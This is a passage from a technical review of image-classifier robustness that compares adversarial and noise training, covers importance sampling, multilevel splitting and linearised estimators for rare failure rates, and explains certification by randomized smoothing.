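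The link is also weak for distortions that do not resemble noise. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86% to 55%, and noise training lowered it further. Reducing contrast moves an image a long way in one specific direction, so a result about random directions does not apply.

### Recent comparisons of training methods

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of robustness on a much larger scale, with 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 (0.031) of the brightness range. The noise was uniform, with the largest change per pixel shown in the column heading. The noise scores count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

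| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct in noise, 0.03 | Correct in noise, 0.08 | Correct in noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% |
| Adversarial, aimed at noise (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 95.46% |

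Adversarial training improved robustness to both adversarial perturbations and noise, while noise training improved only robustness to noise. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training gives robustness to noise "for free", and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at noise. The pattern also holds for Gaussian noise. At the largest setting, a network trained on such noise scored 70.46% and the adversarially trained network scored 91.54%.

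A flat boundary would produce this asymmetry. If the boundary's weights look like draws from a normal distribution, the attack in the table can reach any plane within a Euclidean distance of about 1.4. If training moves the boundary from a distance of 0.05 to 0.3, errors in the strongest noise fall from about 24% to less than one in 100,000, but the attack still succeeds every time. A boundary beyond 1.4 would withstand both the noise and the attack. Accuracy under attack can therefore stay at zero even when the distance increases greatly. A large vision transformer with ordinary training shows the same pattern. It scored 88% in the strongest noise, compared with 47% for the ResNet-18, but neither network withstood AutoAttack on any image.

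The advantage of adversarial training in noise is smaller than it looks in the table, because the noise scores leave out images that the network misclassifies even without noise. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. At 0.08, this share is 86% for noise training and 82% for adversarial training. At 0.12, it is 66% and 80%. The noise-trained networks were also trained only on weak noise, with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel. Ford and colleagues trained with σ up to 0.4 and found that noise training raised the tolerated noise level more than adversarial training did. The comparison therefore does not show that adversarial training beats training on noise as strong as the test noise.

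A compromise is to train against most perturbations instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that this avoids much of the accuracy loss and extra computation of adversarial training. But in *PRBench*, a method of this kind, which concentrated on the worst of 20 random perturbations of each image, had lower clean accuracy than simple noise training and scored slightly lower in noise. It also took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training.

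The last row of the table follows a different idea, which Zhao (2025) proposed in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*. The idea is to train on the failing point that has the largest ball of other failures around it, since removing a wide region of failures should help most in noise. The results are close to those of ordinary adversarial training. This is expected if the boundary is flat, because the point with the largest ball is then the point deepest inside the failure set, which a standard attack also searches for.

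The two goals can still conflict. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate training examples by adding random noise to each step of an attack and give less weight to examples with very high loss. The table compares their method with PGD training.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Correct in the strongest noise |
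|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Their method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 58.99% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Their method | 49.95% | 17.26% | 67.12% |

Robustness to noise rose while robustness to attack fell, and clean accuracy stayed almost the same. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute the loss under attack to the reduced weight on extreme examples. But in their ablation, accuracy under attack was just as low without the weighting, at 32.15% on CIFAR-10 and 16.92% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the random sampling caused the loss.

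This trade-off in averages does not contradict the flat picture for individual images. Images close to the boundary account for most errors in noise, while accuracy under attack depends on how many images are beyond the attack's reach. A training method can move the closest images farther from the boundary but leave fewer images very far from it, which improves accuracy in noise and lowers accuracy under attack. Testing the flat picture requires comparing each image's error rate in noise with its distance to the nearest error, as Ford and colleagues did, but neither benchmark reports both values for each image.

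## Estimating failure probabilities from adversarial attacks

The failure rate of a single image in noise is often too small to measure by counting failures. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes this difficulty using the relative error of one random draw, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For plain sampling this is √((1 − P_f)/P_f), and averaging n draws divides it by √n. At β = 4.75, a flat boundary gives a failure rate of 1.0 in a million, and estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 98 million noisy copies of the image.

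An attack finds a failure with far less computation than random sampling, but one failure is not enough to estimate how often noise causes them. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) notes that safety researchers often treat any successful attack as a conservative sign that an image is not robust, although current models often withstand random noise well. Importance sampling combines the two kinds of test by drawing noise around the adversarial example, where failures are common, and weighting each failure to correct for the choice of sampling region. Structural engineers had already done this with design points. For instance, Hohenbichler and Rackwitz used importance sampling to improve the flat and curvature-corrected estimates, according to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*.

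### Sampling around the nearest failure

Draw displacements r = r* + σZ, so that the noise has its usual strength but its centre is the adversarial example. The weight of a draw is the density of the original noise at r divided by the density of the shifted noise there:

w(r) = exp((‖r*‖² − 2r·r*) / (2σ²)).

The estimate of P_f is the average over all draws, where each failure counts as w(r) and every other draw counts as zero. Its expected value is exactly P_f for any failure set and any centre. A badly chosen centre only increases the number of draws needed, though that number can become impractically large.

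If the boundary is a plane, let Y be the component of Z along r*. A draw fails when Y is at least zero, which happens half the time, and its weight is exp(−β²/2 − βY). The expected value works out to Φ(−β), as it should, and the expected square is exp(β²)Φ(−2β). The squared relative error of one draw is therefore

exp(β²) Φ(−2β) / Φ(−β)² − 1.

The expression does not depend on the dimension d, because the sideways components of the noise affect neither the weight nor whether the draw fails. At β = 4.75 the expression equals 5.38, so 538 draws give a relative error of 10%, compared with 98 million for plain sampling. At β = 2.33 the same error takes 267 draws, compared with 9,900 for plain sampling. For large β the expression grows roughly like 1.25β, whereas the number of draws plain sampling needs grows roughly like exp(β²/2).

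The 538 draws may well take less computation than the search for r*. The ensemble of attacks that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 used at least 4,000 passes through the network per image.

Slight curvature does little harm to the estimate. In the running example with ‖r*‖κ_i = +0.001 in every direction, the boundary is 0.66 noise units farther away where the noise lands, so about a quarter of the draws fail instead of half. Around 500 draws still estimate the true rate of 0.14% to within 10%, without second derivatives, while Breitung's formula gives 0.22%. If the boundary recedes much farther, almost no draws fail, but the user can then move the centre outward along r* until about half of them do. The flat-ended tube is too narrow for the noise, so practically every draw misses it and the estimate is zero, which is close enough to the true rate of less than one in 10^15.

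### When the attack's point is not the nearest

An attack can overstate the distance to the boundary by overshooting the boundary in the right direction or by reaching it in the wrong direction. Both errors affect the flat estimate in the same way, but they affect importance sampling very differently.

Suppose the centre is b noise units from the image along r* and s noise units to the side. For a flat boundary, the expected square of the weighted draw becomes

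exp(s²) · exp(b²) Φ(−(β + b)).

The table gives the number of draws needed for a relative error of 10% at β = 4.75. In the last column, the attack finds a point on the boundary, but to one side of the nearest failure point.

| Distance overstated by | Draws, right direction but too far | Draws, on the boundary but off to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 540 | 540 |
| 5% | 540 | 6,400 |
| 10% | 580 | 73,000 |
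| 20% | 810 | 13 million |

Overshooting by 10% makes the flat estimate twelve times too low, but importance sampling needs only about 40 extra draws to compensate. A sideways error requires many more draws because of the factor exp(s²). If the point were on the boundary but 10% too far away, 540 draws would give a relative error of about 116%. Most runs would underestimate the probability, since much of the total comes from a few draws with very large weights.

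DeepFool also tends to make sideways errors, as the search results for modern networks showed. If the boundary is flat, the projection step described earlier removes such an error at once. The lecture slides *Security of AI/ML* (Furon, 2024) describe an attack called Boundary Projection that includes this kind of correction. It first leaves the correct region as fast as possible, then moves along the boundary toward the image with steps inspired by the engineers' HL-RF search. It performs best within about 50 iterations.

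With few variables, widening the sampling noise can guard against a badly chosen centre. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) gives an example with two Gaussian variables. A standard engineering package found a supposed design point 4.38 standard deviations out and, treating the boundary as flat, wrongly estimated the failure probability at 5.9 in a million. Importance sampling with a standard deviation of about three instead of one gave a good answer after 5,000 runs of the model. This approach fails for images because they have so many dimensions. Widening the noise by only 10% multiplies the expected square of the importance weights by about 1.015 for each sideways dimension, or about 10^20 over 3,071 of them. The sampling noise must therefore have almost exactly the same spread as the original noise in nearly every direction.

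### Attack-driven sampling on image classifiers

In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) applied this idea to trained networks. They used attacks to guide the sampling and compared the result with the flat estimate, the curvature-corrected estimate and a general-purpose method called cross-entropy importance sampling. They report accurate failure rates for various models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet.

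Cross-entropy sampling searches a family of distributions for one that produces failures efficiently, without needing an attack. It typically draws samples, keeps those closest to failure and refits the distribution to them. This refitting becomes inaccurate in high dimensions. If the new centre is the average of k failing draws, each sideways coordinate has an error of about 1/√k noise units, so the total squared error s² over all d coordinates is about d/k. With a thousand failing draws, the factor exp(s²) is about 20 for a CIFAR-10 image and above 10^65 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 numbers. An attack can use a gradient to find the direction to failure without this sampling error, which is a good reason to prefer it.

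The sampling variance for a plane is the same in any dimension, so it cannot explain the limit at ImageNet size. Small errors that add up over pixels are a plausible cause. At β = 4.75, a sideways error of 0.01 noise units per pixel in the attack's point raises the number of draws needed by about 43% on CIFAR-10 and by a factor of about four million on ImageNet. Curvature also adds up, over tangent directions. ImageNet has 49 times as many of these as CIFAR-10, so the average curvature that moved the boundary by 0.66 noise units in the running example would move it by 32. Draws around r* would then almost always or almost never fail, depending on the sign of the curvature. Moving the centre along r* could correct for this curvature, but not for a sideways error.

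In his thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, Tit (2024) also stresses that classical reliability methods are hard to apply to the high-dimensional data of deep learning. His main result is an algorithm that makes importance sampling easier to apply to classifiers with gradients.

The software package from Thales lets users run several of these estimators on their own networks. Its repository lists plain sampling, the flat estimate and importance sampling, but no curvature-corrected estimate. For the flat estimate and importance sampling, users can find the design point with a Newton search or an attack from the Foolbox library. The noise can be Gaussian or uniform. The package can also repeat each experiment, ten times in the repository's example, to measure how much the estimates vary. Close agreement between repeats suggests that the random draws add little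 error, but repeats that start from the same adversarial example can all miss the same failures.

### Several failure regions

Suppose the boundary has ten flat pieces at right angles to one another, each 4.75 noise units from the image. Each piece accounts for about one failure per million draws of the noise, so the true rate is about ten in a million. If the sampling is centred on one of the pieces, half the draws fail and the weights behave exactly as they would for a single plane. With 540 draws, the estimate is 1.0 in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. Nothing in the output suggests that this estimate leaves out nine tenths of the failures.

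The estimator is still unbiased, because in rare cases a draw will land beyond one of the other pieces with an enormous weight, and over unlimited runs these draws would make up the difference. But the chance that any of the 540 draws reaches another piece is about 0.5%, and most draws that did would have weights too small to matter.

This worry is realistic for trained networks. Paiton and colleagues found failures along fifty perpendicular directions around every CIFAR-10 image they tested, which a single flat boundary cannot explain.

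Plain sampling with stronger noise is a check that takes little computation. Doubling σ in the example halves β to 2.375. If only one piece existed, 0.9% of noisy images would fail, but with ten pieces 8.4% fail, and a thousand samples are enough to tell the difference. The check is not conclusive, because stronger noise also reaches failures that hardly matter at the original strength.

Sampling around several points at once solves this problem. Each draw uses one of the r centres, chosen at random, and its weight is the original noise density divided by the average of the r shifted densities. With all ten centres in the example, about 540 draws in total are again enough. Finding the centres is the difficult part. One practical approach is to run a separate attack for each wrong label, though one label can have several failure regions and the attack may miss some of them.

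### Enumerating the dominating points

Bai and colleagues give a procedure that finds every centre the sampling needs, for networks of ReLU units and for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. They call these centres dominating points. For isotropic noise, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the failure nearest to the image.
2. Draw the plane through it at right angles to its displacement, and remove everything beyond that plane from the search.
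3. Find the nearest failure in what remains, and repeat until no failures remain.

The first dominating point is r*. If the failure set is convex, it lies entirely beyond the first plane, so one dominating point is enough. If failures lie on several sides of the image, or the boundary bends toward the image, the procedure continues looking for more dominating points.

Each search has to find the true minimum, so an ordinary attack is not good enough. Bai and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, a form of exact optimisation in which some variables may take only whole values. A ReLU unit turns its input z into y = max(z, 0). If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, one variable b that can only be 0 or 1 reproduces the unit exactly:

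y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

When b is 0, the unit is off and y must be zero. When b is 1, the unit is on and y must equal z. The whole network becomes a list of linear constraints with one binary variable b per unit, and the solver minimises the squared distance subject to them. Pooling layers and decision trees can be translated in a similar way.

Bai and colleagues prove that the estimator built on this exact search is asymptotically optimal. They define failure as the network's output exceeding a threshold. As the threshold rises, the failure probability shrinks exponentially, while the squared relative error of a single draw grows no faster than some power of the threshold. The guarantee holds for any piecewise linear predictor whose output can exceed every threshold, but it doesn't bound the number of dominating points or the time the solver takes to find them.

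One test used a random forest with two inputs, built from three trees of about 600 nodes each. The procedure found a single dominating point, at (3.05, 2.65). As the noise got weaker and failures rarer, the procedure's relative error per draw rose from about 2.5 to 5, while the error from sampling uniformly in a box around the failure region rose from 5 to 40. At the weakest noise level, 10% accuracy would take 2,500 draws with the procedure and 160,000 with uniform sampling.

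This approach is much harder to apply to images. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried it on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two layers of 20 ReLU units, which classifies about 95% of test digits correctly. Even for this tiny network, the number of dominating points was "huge". Geometry alone can make the number large. If every direction from the image eventually leads to failure, the planes have to enclose the image, which takes at least 785 planes in 784 dimensions.

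The same study compares estimators that use different numbers of dominating points and argues that judging them by their variance is too conservative. A distant failure region contributes little to the failure rate, but it can inflate the variance enormously because the very rare draws that land there have huge weights. If the nearest piece of the boundary is at 4.75 noise units, leaving out a piece at 6 lowers the estimate by only 0.1%. But about a thousand such pieces would double the true rate, so leaving out distant points is safe only when there are not too many of them.

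When simulations take a lot of computation, engineers often find the failure regions with a surrogate, an approximation to the limit-state function that is quick to evaluate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) trains a surrogate to locate the failure boundary and uses it to construct a sampling distribution. According to the paper, surrogates easily overcome the limits of the flat and curvature-corrected estimates. The paper also claims a guarantee that an earlier method of the same kind lacks, because the new method's samples eventually come close to every point in the space. This is useful for a problem with a handful of variables but offers little help with a CIFAR-10 image, where testing just a high and a low value of every number would take 2^3,072 samples.

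### Linearising every class boundary at once

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, avoid the search for failures altogether. They approximate every class's score by a linear function around the clean image, so that each rival class k has a flat boundary at a distance of

β_k = (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / (σ‖∇f_c(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖)

in noise units. Without the division by σ, this is the distance that DeepFool calculates for rival k in its first step.

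Adding up the nine probabilities Φ(−β_k) for a ten-class problem would count noise that crosses two boundaries twice. How often that happens depends on the angles between the boundaries. If u_k is the unit normal of boundary k, the noise components along u_j and u_k are normal variables with correlation u_j·u_k. The image keeps its label when none of the components reaches its boundary, so

P_f ≈ 1 − Φ_C(β_1, …, β_{L−1}),

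where C is the matrix of these correlations and Φ_C is the probability that normal variables with those correlations all stay below the given values. If nine boundaries are each 2.33 noise units away, the failure rate is 8.6% when their normals are at right angles and 1% when they all point the same way. Han and colleagues found strong correlations in real networks, so treating the boundaries as independent would give wrong answers.

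Φ_C has no simple formula, and software normally estimates it by sampling. But this sampling takes place in L − 1 dimensions instead of d and doesn't involve the network. The approach needs one gradient per class, whereas plain sampling needed roughly 10,000 noisy copies per image for a stable estimate on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

The formula is exact for linear scores. For two classes whose score difference has a quadratic term, Han and colleagues bound the error by a constant times σλ/‖u‖, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the quadratic term, u is the gradient of the linear term and σ is the total length of the noise. With more classes, they multiply the ratios for all the rivals together, so the bound would imply zero error if even one boundary were flat, however curved the others were. The two-class bound is therefore safer to rely on, but its constant can be large, and has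 to grow like √d if the score difference bends equally in every direction.

Linearising at the clean image also ignores how the scores behave at the noisy images. Han and colleagues' second estimator, the MMSE estimator, uses a linear function that stays accurate over larger perturbations. Under Gaussian noise, the linear function with the least mean squared error takes the average noisy score as its value at the clean image and the average gradient as its slope. For the paraboloid in the running example, this fit moves the plane back by ½σΣκ_i noise units, which produces the shifted plane described earlier and the correct failure rate of 0.14%. Average scores and gradients are also much easier to estimate than a rare failure rate.

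Han and colleagues report that their estimators are accurate and efficient on standard networks. They use the estimators to find the most vulnerable images in a dataset and to compare classes, and they find that standard models are considerably more robust for some classes than for others. These uses depend more on ranking images than on exact probabilities. A linear fit is riskier for very rare failures, because a small region of failures far out in the noise can account for most of the true failure rate while hardly affecting the average score.

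### Multilevel splitting

Splitting breaks one rare event into a sequence of more common ones, each a little closer to failure than the last. It needs neither an attack nor a linear approximation. Webb and colleagues introduced a version for neural networks in 2019, and Tit, Furon and Rousset turned splitting into a statistical test in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021).

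Furon explains Last Particle, the algorithm they built on. It starts with N noisy copies of the image and computes the margin of each. It discards the copy with the largest margin, the one farthest from failing, and replaces it with a new noisy copy whose margin is below that value. It repeats this, lowering the largest margin each time, until that margin reaches zero and every copy fails.

Each replacement removes on average about 1/N of the noise that still lies below the ceiling. More exactly, if p is the probability that noise gives a margin below the ceiling after m replacements, ln(1/p) has mean m/N and standard deviation √m/N. To test whether a failure rate is below some critical value p_c, the user runs

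m ≈ ¼(z + √(z² + 4N ln(1/p_c)))²

replacements and passes the image if the ceiling is still above zero. With z = 1.645, an image whose true failure rate exceeds p_c passes at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of copies, even two, and so does not depend on having a large sample. With N = 2, a critical rate of 10^−15 takes about 85 replacements, and 10^−50 takes about 257.

Measuring the failure rate takes longer than testing it against a threshold. The relative error of the estimate is about √(ln(1/P_f)/N), so a relative error of 10% at a rate of one in a million needs about 1,400 copies and 19,000 replacements. Each replacement is usually made by duplicating a surviving copy and moving it in small random steps that keep its margin below the ceiling, and each step takes a pass through the network. At 20 steps per replacement, the total is about 380,000 passes, compared with 98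 million for plain sampling and 540 for importance sampling around a known nearest failure on a flat boundary.

The random steps can also invalidate the guarantee, because the theory assumes that every new copy is an independent draw from the noise below the ceiling, and a short random walk only approximates one. Furon's slides include a test on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with 225 combinations of network and safety property. An exact verification tool proved 107 cases safe, found violations in 112 and left six undecided. The splitting test, with a critical rate of 10^−50, passed all 107 safe cases and caught 103 of the 112 cases with violations, but passed the other nine.

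The researchers' explanation is that the critical rate was not low enough, and they note that ten repeated runs gave the same decisions. But these networks have only five inputs, so a region with a probability of 10^−50 under uniform noise would be about the size of a box whose sides are each a ten-billionth of the allowed range. It seems more likely that the random walks never reached the violations, which would also produce the same wrong answer in all ten runs.

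On MNIST, the slides compare splitting with DeepPoly, a verification method that proves no failure exists within a maximum change per pixel. Splitting tested only whether uniform noise of the same size causes failures more than once in 10^35 draws.

| Largest change per pixel | Images proved safe by DeepPoly | Images that passed the splitting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
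| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The gap may arise both because DeepPoly fails to prove that some safe images are safe and because other images have adversarial examples that noise almost never hits. The table doesn't show how much each contributes, so the true share of images without any adversarial example probably lies between the columns.

Splitting also runs on ImageNet networks, where Tit and Furon's importance sampling does not. With a critical rate of 10^−15, a ResNet-50 passed the test on 81% of 100 correctly classified images when the noise changed each pixel by at most 0.02, and on 59% at 0.06. The test took an average of between 1,160 and 1,537 evaluations of the network per image, or about half a minute on one graphics processor. Two copies are enough for a yes-or-no answer, but not for a precise estimate of the rate. At 10^−15, the standard deviation of ln(1/p) is about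 4.6, so a single run can easily be off by a factor of 100.

The method has two practical drawbacks, both acknowledged in the slides. Its steps must run one after another, which leaves much of a graphics processor's capacity unused, and it ignores the network's gradients. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) addresses the second with an estimator for networks whose gradients are available. The 2021 team had suggested Langevin and Hamiltonian moves as the next step, which use the gradient to steer each copy instead of moving it at random. Such moves should reach rare failures sooner, but unless the algorithm corrects for the steering, the copies no longer follow the noise distribution and the estimated failure rate is biased.

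Furon questions how much such tiny failure rates matter in practice. An ImageNet classifier mislabels about 20% of ordinary test images, so knowing that it mislabels fewer than one in 10^15 noisy copies of one correctly labelled image adds little confidence in the whole system. He also points out that the failure rate does not show how to make a network more robust. An adversarial example is more useful for this, because it shows a specific change to the image that the network should have withstood.

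## Certifying classifiers with Gaussian noise

A classifier that rarely fails in noise can still be attacked, because a region of misclassified inputs can lie close to an image and be too thin for noise to hit often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses the same failure rate to get a guarantee for a modified classifier. This smoothed classifier runs any base classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. The paper proves a certified radius around each image, a distance within which the smoothed classifier's label cannot change. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a weaker guarantee with tools from differential privacy, a theory about protecting individuals' data. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be guaranteed by knowing only how often the base classifier gives each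 label under noise.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the correct label to x + σZ, so that P_f = 1 − p. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier is correct at x. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the smoothed classifier stays correct as long as the base classifier fails on x + δ + σZ with probability below one half. The shape of the failure set is unknown, so the proof uses the set that makes failure at x + δ most likely among all sets with probability P_f at x.

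At a displacement r from x, the density of the noise around x + δ divided by the density of the noise around x is

exp((2r·δ − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on the component of r along δ and increases with it. Each point in the failure set uses up some of the allowed probability at x and adds that amount, multiplied by the ratio, to the failure probability at x + δ. The most damaging set therefore consists of the points with the highest ratios, which form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

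The argument is a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Let H be the half-space and A any other set with the same probability at x. The part of H outside A and the part of A outside H then have equal probability at x. The density ratio is at least some value t everywhere in H and at most t everywhere else. Moving the noise to x + δ therefore multiplies the probability of H's part by at least t and the probability of A's part by at most t, so H is then at least as probable as A.

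For H to have probability P_f at x, its edge must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. Moving the input by δ brings the edge closer by ‖δ‖, so the failure rate at x + δ is at most

Φ(‖δ‖/σ − Φ⁻¹(p)).

This is below one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

which is the certified radius. If the base classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies, R is 2.33σ. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier's architecture, and the formula doesn't contain the dimension. It also works if p is only a lower bound on the true probability. No larger radius can follow from p alone, because for any longer perturbation there is a half-space classifier with the same p whose smoothed label changes.

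If the failures are divided among several wrong labels, the vote share of the strongest rival gives a larger radius. With p_A for the top label and p_B for the runner-up, the general formula of Cohen and colleagues is

R = ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, this formula gives a certified radius of 0.58σ, while the simpler formula gives none because p_A is below 1/2.

Smoothing can also certify decisions that use a threshold other than a majority. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, consider safety filters that flag an input when the share of "unsafe" votes, p, exceeds a threshold τ. The filter keeps flagging the input within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). For p = 0.9, this radius is 1.28σ with a threshold of 0.5 and 2.93σ with a threshold of 0.05. They also extend the proof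 to inputs that combine an image with text, where separate certificates for the two parts don't guarantee robustness against an attacker who changes both.

### The radius as a reliability index

Since Φ⁻¹(p) equals −Φ⁻¹(P_f), the certified radius is σ times the generalised reliability index. This radius is the distance at which a flat boundary would produce the observed failure rate.

The flat estimate Φ(−β) uses the same relation in the other direction, to approximate a probability from the distance to the nearest failure. The result can be too high or too low. The distance that the certificate computes from the probability is guaranteed, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

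The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. In the flat-ended tube described earlier, the base classifier fails 0.233 from the image, but the smoothed classifier is safe out to about 0.8, because the generalised index is about 8 at σ = 0.1. To get this protection, the system has to run the vote every time it classifies an image.

Running the vote takes much less computation than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 noisy copies. With so few votes the result can be too close to call, and their procedure then returns no answer. This happened for 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

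Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, begin from an equivalent statement of the result, which is that moving the input by a distance s changes its generalised index by at most s/σ. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change while the index is above zero, so an index of 3 guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance of 3σ. For the base classifier, σ times the index is instead an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest failure, by the isoperimetric inequality.

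### What the certificate gives for curved boundaries

In the running example with σ = 0.1, the two slightly curved boundaries had failure rates of 0.14% and 4.8%, which give certified radii of 0.299 and 0.167.

When the boundary bends away from the image, the certified radius is therefore larger than the distance to the base classifier's nearest adversarial example. That example lies on the base classifier's decision boundary, but only about a quarter of its noisy copies land in the failure set, so the vote is still clearly correct. When the boundary bends toward the image, smoothing can make a correct prediction wrong. The base classifier still labels an image moved by 0.2 along r* correctly, but about 63% of the image's noisy copies fail, so the smoothed classifier is wrong.

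The table compares the certified radius with the smoothed classifier's true distance to failure, calculated from the shape of each boundary.

| Base classifier's boundary | Failure rate | Base classifier's nearest failure | Certified radius | Smoothed classifier's nearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1% | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| ‖r*‖κ = +0.001 in every direction | 0.14% | 0.233 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
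| ‖r*‖κ = −0.001 in every direction | 4.8% | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| ‖r*‖κ = +3 in two directions | 0.21% | 0.233 | 0.286 | 0.341 |
| Failure everywhere outside a ball centred on the image | 1% | 5.71 | 0.233 | 1.36 |

When the decision boundary is a plane, the certificate is exact at every noise level. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear two-class classifier doesn't change it. Slight curvature spread over thousands of directions acts on noise like a shifted plane, so the certificate falls short of the true distance by about one part in 7,000.

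The certified radius falls further short of the true radius when the boundary's position varies from one noise draw to the next. When the boundary curves strongly in two directions, it is close for some draws and far away for others, and the certified radius is 16% too short.

The certificate is much looser for the ball. The failures all lie just beyond the usual length of the noise, spread evenly over every direction. But the certificate must hold even if they all lie on one side, in which case moving the image by 0.233 could make the smoothed classifier fail. Moving the image by one unit in any direction only increases the noisy image's typical distance from the centre of the ball from 5.54 to 5.63, which is still inside the ball. The smoothed classifier doesn't fail until the image has moved 1.36, nearly six times the certified radius.

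This gap grows with the dimension. For a ball-shaped safe region with the same σ and a 1% failure rate, the certified radius is 0.233 in every dimension, but the true distance is 0.29 in two dimensions, 1.36 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.6 for an ImageNet image.

### Cones and two-piece boundaries

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, prove a result of this kind for two simple boundary shapes, a cone with its tip at the input and a pair of flat pieces that meet at an angle. They compare the lowest vote share that an attack of a given length can cause with the lowest share that the certificate must allow for. The difference grows as the cone gets narrower or the angle sharper. For the sharpest shapes it approaches 1 in high dimensions, so the certificate guarantees nothing even though the true vote is almost unanimous.

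Their proof uses noise drawn uniformly from a ball of fixed radius, and its most extreme part doesn't carry over to Gaussian noise. Uniform noise never reaches points outside the ball, so the certificate has to allow for failures at all of them. Gaussian noise can reach every point, so as the failure set shrinks to a needle and its probability goes to zero, the certified radius grows without limit. As in the analysis of Sutton and colleagues, part of the effect of dimension comes from keeping the ball's radius fixed. If the radius grows like σ√d instead, the gap for a needle and an attack of length 2σ levels off at about 68 percentage points. The centred ball shows that, even with Gaussian noise, a single vote share contains no information about where the failures are.

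Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether this matters for trained networks. If the boundary were flat, the share of correct votes would fall as the ball of noise gets larger. When they enlarged the radius by 0.05 for three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificate is too cautious for those images. The count includes increases of any size, though, so it doesn't show how much the certificates underestimate the radius, and near-ties could account for much of the count.

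To remedy this, they probe the base classifier with several kinds of noise during certification but keep the original noise for the vote, so accuracy is unaffected. The vote share under each additional kind of noise rules out some of the failure sets that the certificate would otherwise have to account for. With enough kinds of noise, the certificate gets arbitrarily close to the true limit, but the number their proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension. Prior knowledge of the boundary's shape can reduce this number drastically.

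Adding a second kind of noise can greatly increase the certified radius. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a second vote share, measured only on noise shorter than some limit. Suppose the base classifier never fails within a distance that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, as with the centred ball. They prove that, for large enough d, a certificate using both shares reaches at least 0.02σ√d, while the standard certificate stays at a fixed multiple of σ. For an ImageNet image, 0.02√d is about 7.8. The theorem requires a modified Gaussian with more of its probability near the centre, and real networks satisfy the no-failure assumption for only some images. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their method consistently certified larger radii than the standard certificate.

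Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, describe a persistent gap between the robustness that smoothing certifies and the robustness that attacks find in practice. They derive larger certified radii by assuming a limit on how steeply the base classifier's outputs can change. They argue that training on noisy images tends to produce such a limit locally. The larger radii are guaranteed only if the limit holds, whereas the standard certificate doesn't require it.

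### Certificates that use the gradient

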